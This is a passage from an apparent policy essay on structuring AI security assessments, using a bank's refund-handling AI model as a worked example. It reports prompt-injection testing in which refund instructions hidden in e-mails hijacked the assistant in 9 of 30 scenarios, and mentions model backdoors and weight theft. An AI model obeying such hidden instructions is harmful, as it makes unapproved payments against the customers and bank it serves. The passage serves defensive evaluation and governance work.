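The claim rests on the assumptions that the attacker hasn't stolen a customer's password, that no employee is helping, and that the confirmation page shows the true amount and card. It doesn't cover a dishonest customer who logs in and confirms a refund he isn't owed, so the bank needs a separate case for that, based on its refund limits.

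Some doubt remains even if the assumptions hold, because each statement could still be false. The chance that the claim fails is at most the sum of the chances that each statement is false:

P(claim fails) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄

This holds whether or not the doubts are independent. If the assessor puts them at 4%, 1%, 2% and 1%, the overall doubt is at most 8%. The four figures are her judgement, so the 8% is no more reliable than they are. They still show where more work would help most. The first statement is the most doubtful because the audit has already found one forgotten payment route, and there may be another.

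The result is no longer valid if the bank changes the refund tool or the login page, gives the assistant a new tool or credential, or connects another program to its payments. It remains valid if the hosted model is updated, because it holds even if the model sends any request an attacker wants, and only the 9 out of 30 figure has to be measured again.

### What to record instead of "NA" or "yes"

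AI Verify could ask for a short record of each claim. The bank's might look like this:

| Claim | Attacker | Method | Result | Date | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved refunds | Outsider with e-mail but no login | Code review, 400 direct requests, e-mail tests, access audit | Supported, after the bank closed one route | 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027, or any change to payments, login or the assistant's permissions |
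| The assistant ignores refund instructions hidden in e-mails | Testers who know the defences | 30 scenarios, up to 100 attempts each | Not supported: failed in 9 scenarios | 1 December 2026 | Any change to the model, prompt or filter |
| No customer's details reach another person | Outsider with e-mail but no login | None yet | Not assessed; test planned for January | – | – |
| The hosted model has no backdoor | Anyone able to alter the model or its training data | Request to the host for training and access records | Could not assess; the host sent no records | 1 December 2026 | Contract renewal |
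| Nobody can steal model weights from the bank's copy of the assistant | – | – | Not applicable; the bank holds no copy | 1 December 2026 | If the bank hosts a model itself |

The last three rows mean very different things, but a form could have recorded them all as "NA". The second row would be embarrassing to publish, but it shows why the bank needed the confirmation step.

The attacker column needs the most care, because "skilled testers" is vague. Gekker and colleagues suggest red-teaming specifications that set out, for each type of attacker, the team's expertise, time and initial access. This topic ranked second for cost-effectiveness among all those considered at their workshop. Until such specifications exist, the bank can state the number of testers, the days they spent and what they knew.

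The bank can also automate part of the record, as Lupo and colleagues recommend. A small program could send the refund tool an unconfirmed £1 request every night from a test account. If the tool ever paid one, the first claim would immediately change to "not supported".

### Objections

Small firms may not be able to afford the two-week test described earlier, which takes about 150 hours and would cost £15,000 at £100 an hour. But the amount of testing should depend on what the system can do. A florist's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, and has no access to customer records or payments, needs little more than a check of its permissions. If 1,000 shops use the same chatbot, its supplier can pay for one thorough test at £15 per shop, and each shop can check its own settings. Gekker and colleagues likewise want deeper assessments for more sensitive systems, without lowering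 the standard for high-risk ones. A small firm whose agent handles money may still be unable to afford to test it, in which case a person should make the payments.

Any single score can create false confidence. With equal weights, a filter that blocks and logs the attack in 23 of 24 scenarios and misses the other scores 96%. If the attack it misses is hidden text in e-mails, it is the wrong filter for the bank. Scoring by the weakest control avoids this problem but can make every system look the same. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible score, and strengthening eight controls made no difference. Assessing separate claims avoids both problems, because each failure stays visible and a repair changes the result for the claim it affects. But a company can still choose only claims that it expects to pass, so a governance framework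 should specify some of them, starting with claims about the worst things the system could do.

**Published results can help attackers** if they include working attacks or flaws that the company hasn't repaired. SecureIQLab plans to publish the aims of its scenarios but gives the details only on request. It will report new flaws privately first, to give the vendor time to repair them. The bank can similarly publish the number of failed scenarios without the e-mails that caused them. An attacker would learn that hidden instructions sometimes work, but he could find that out by sending a few e-mails. Prompt injection may never have a complete repair, so the bank should limit what a hijacked assistant can do before publishing those results.

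Companies choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had the same problem, and after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, US law restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI security, along with regular changes of assessor and government spot checks. They also suggest learning from the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Full-time inspectors would be excessive for a bank's chatbot, but they might suit a developer that rents its model to thousands of companies.

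As a cheaper safeguard, the body that runs the framework could pick a few assessments at random and pay a second assessor to repeat them without seeing the first results. This would discourage leniency and reveal honest disagreement, which was common even when two assessors used the same scoring guide on the same files.
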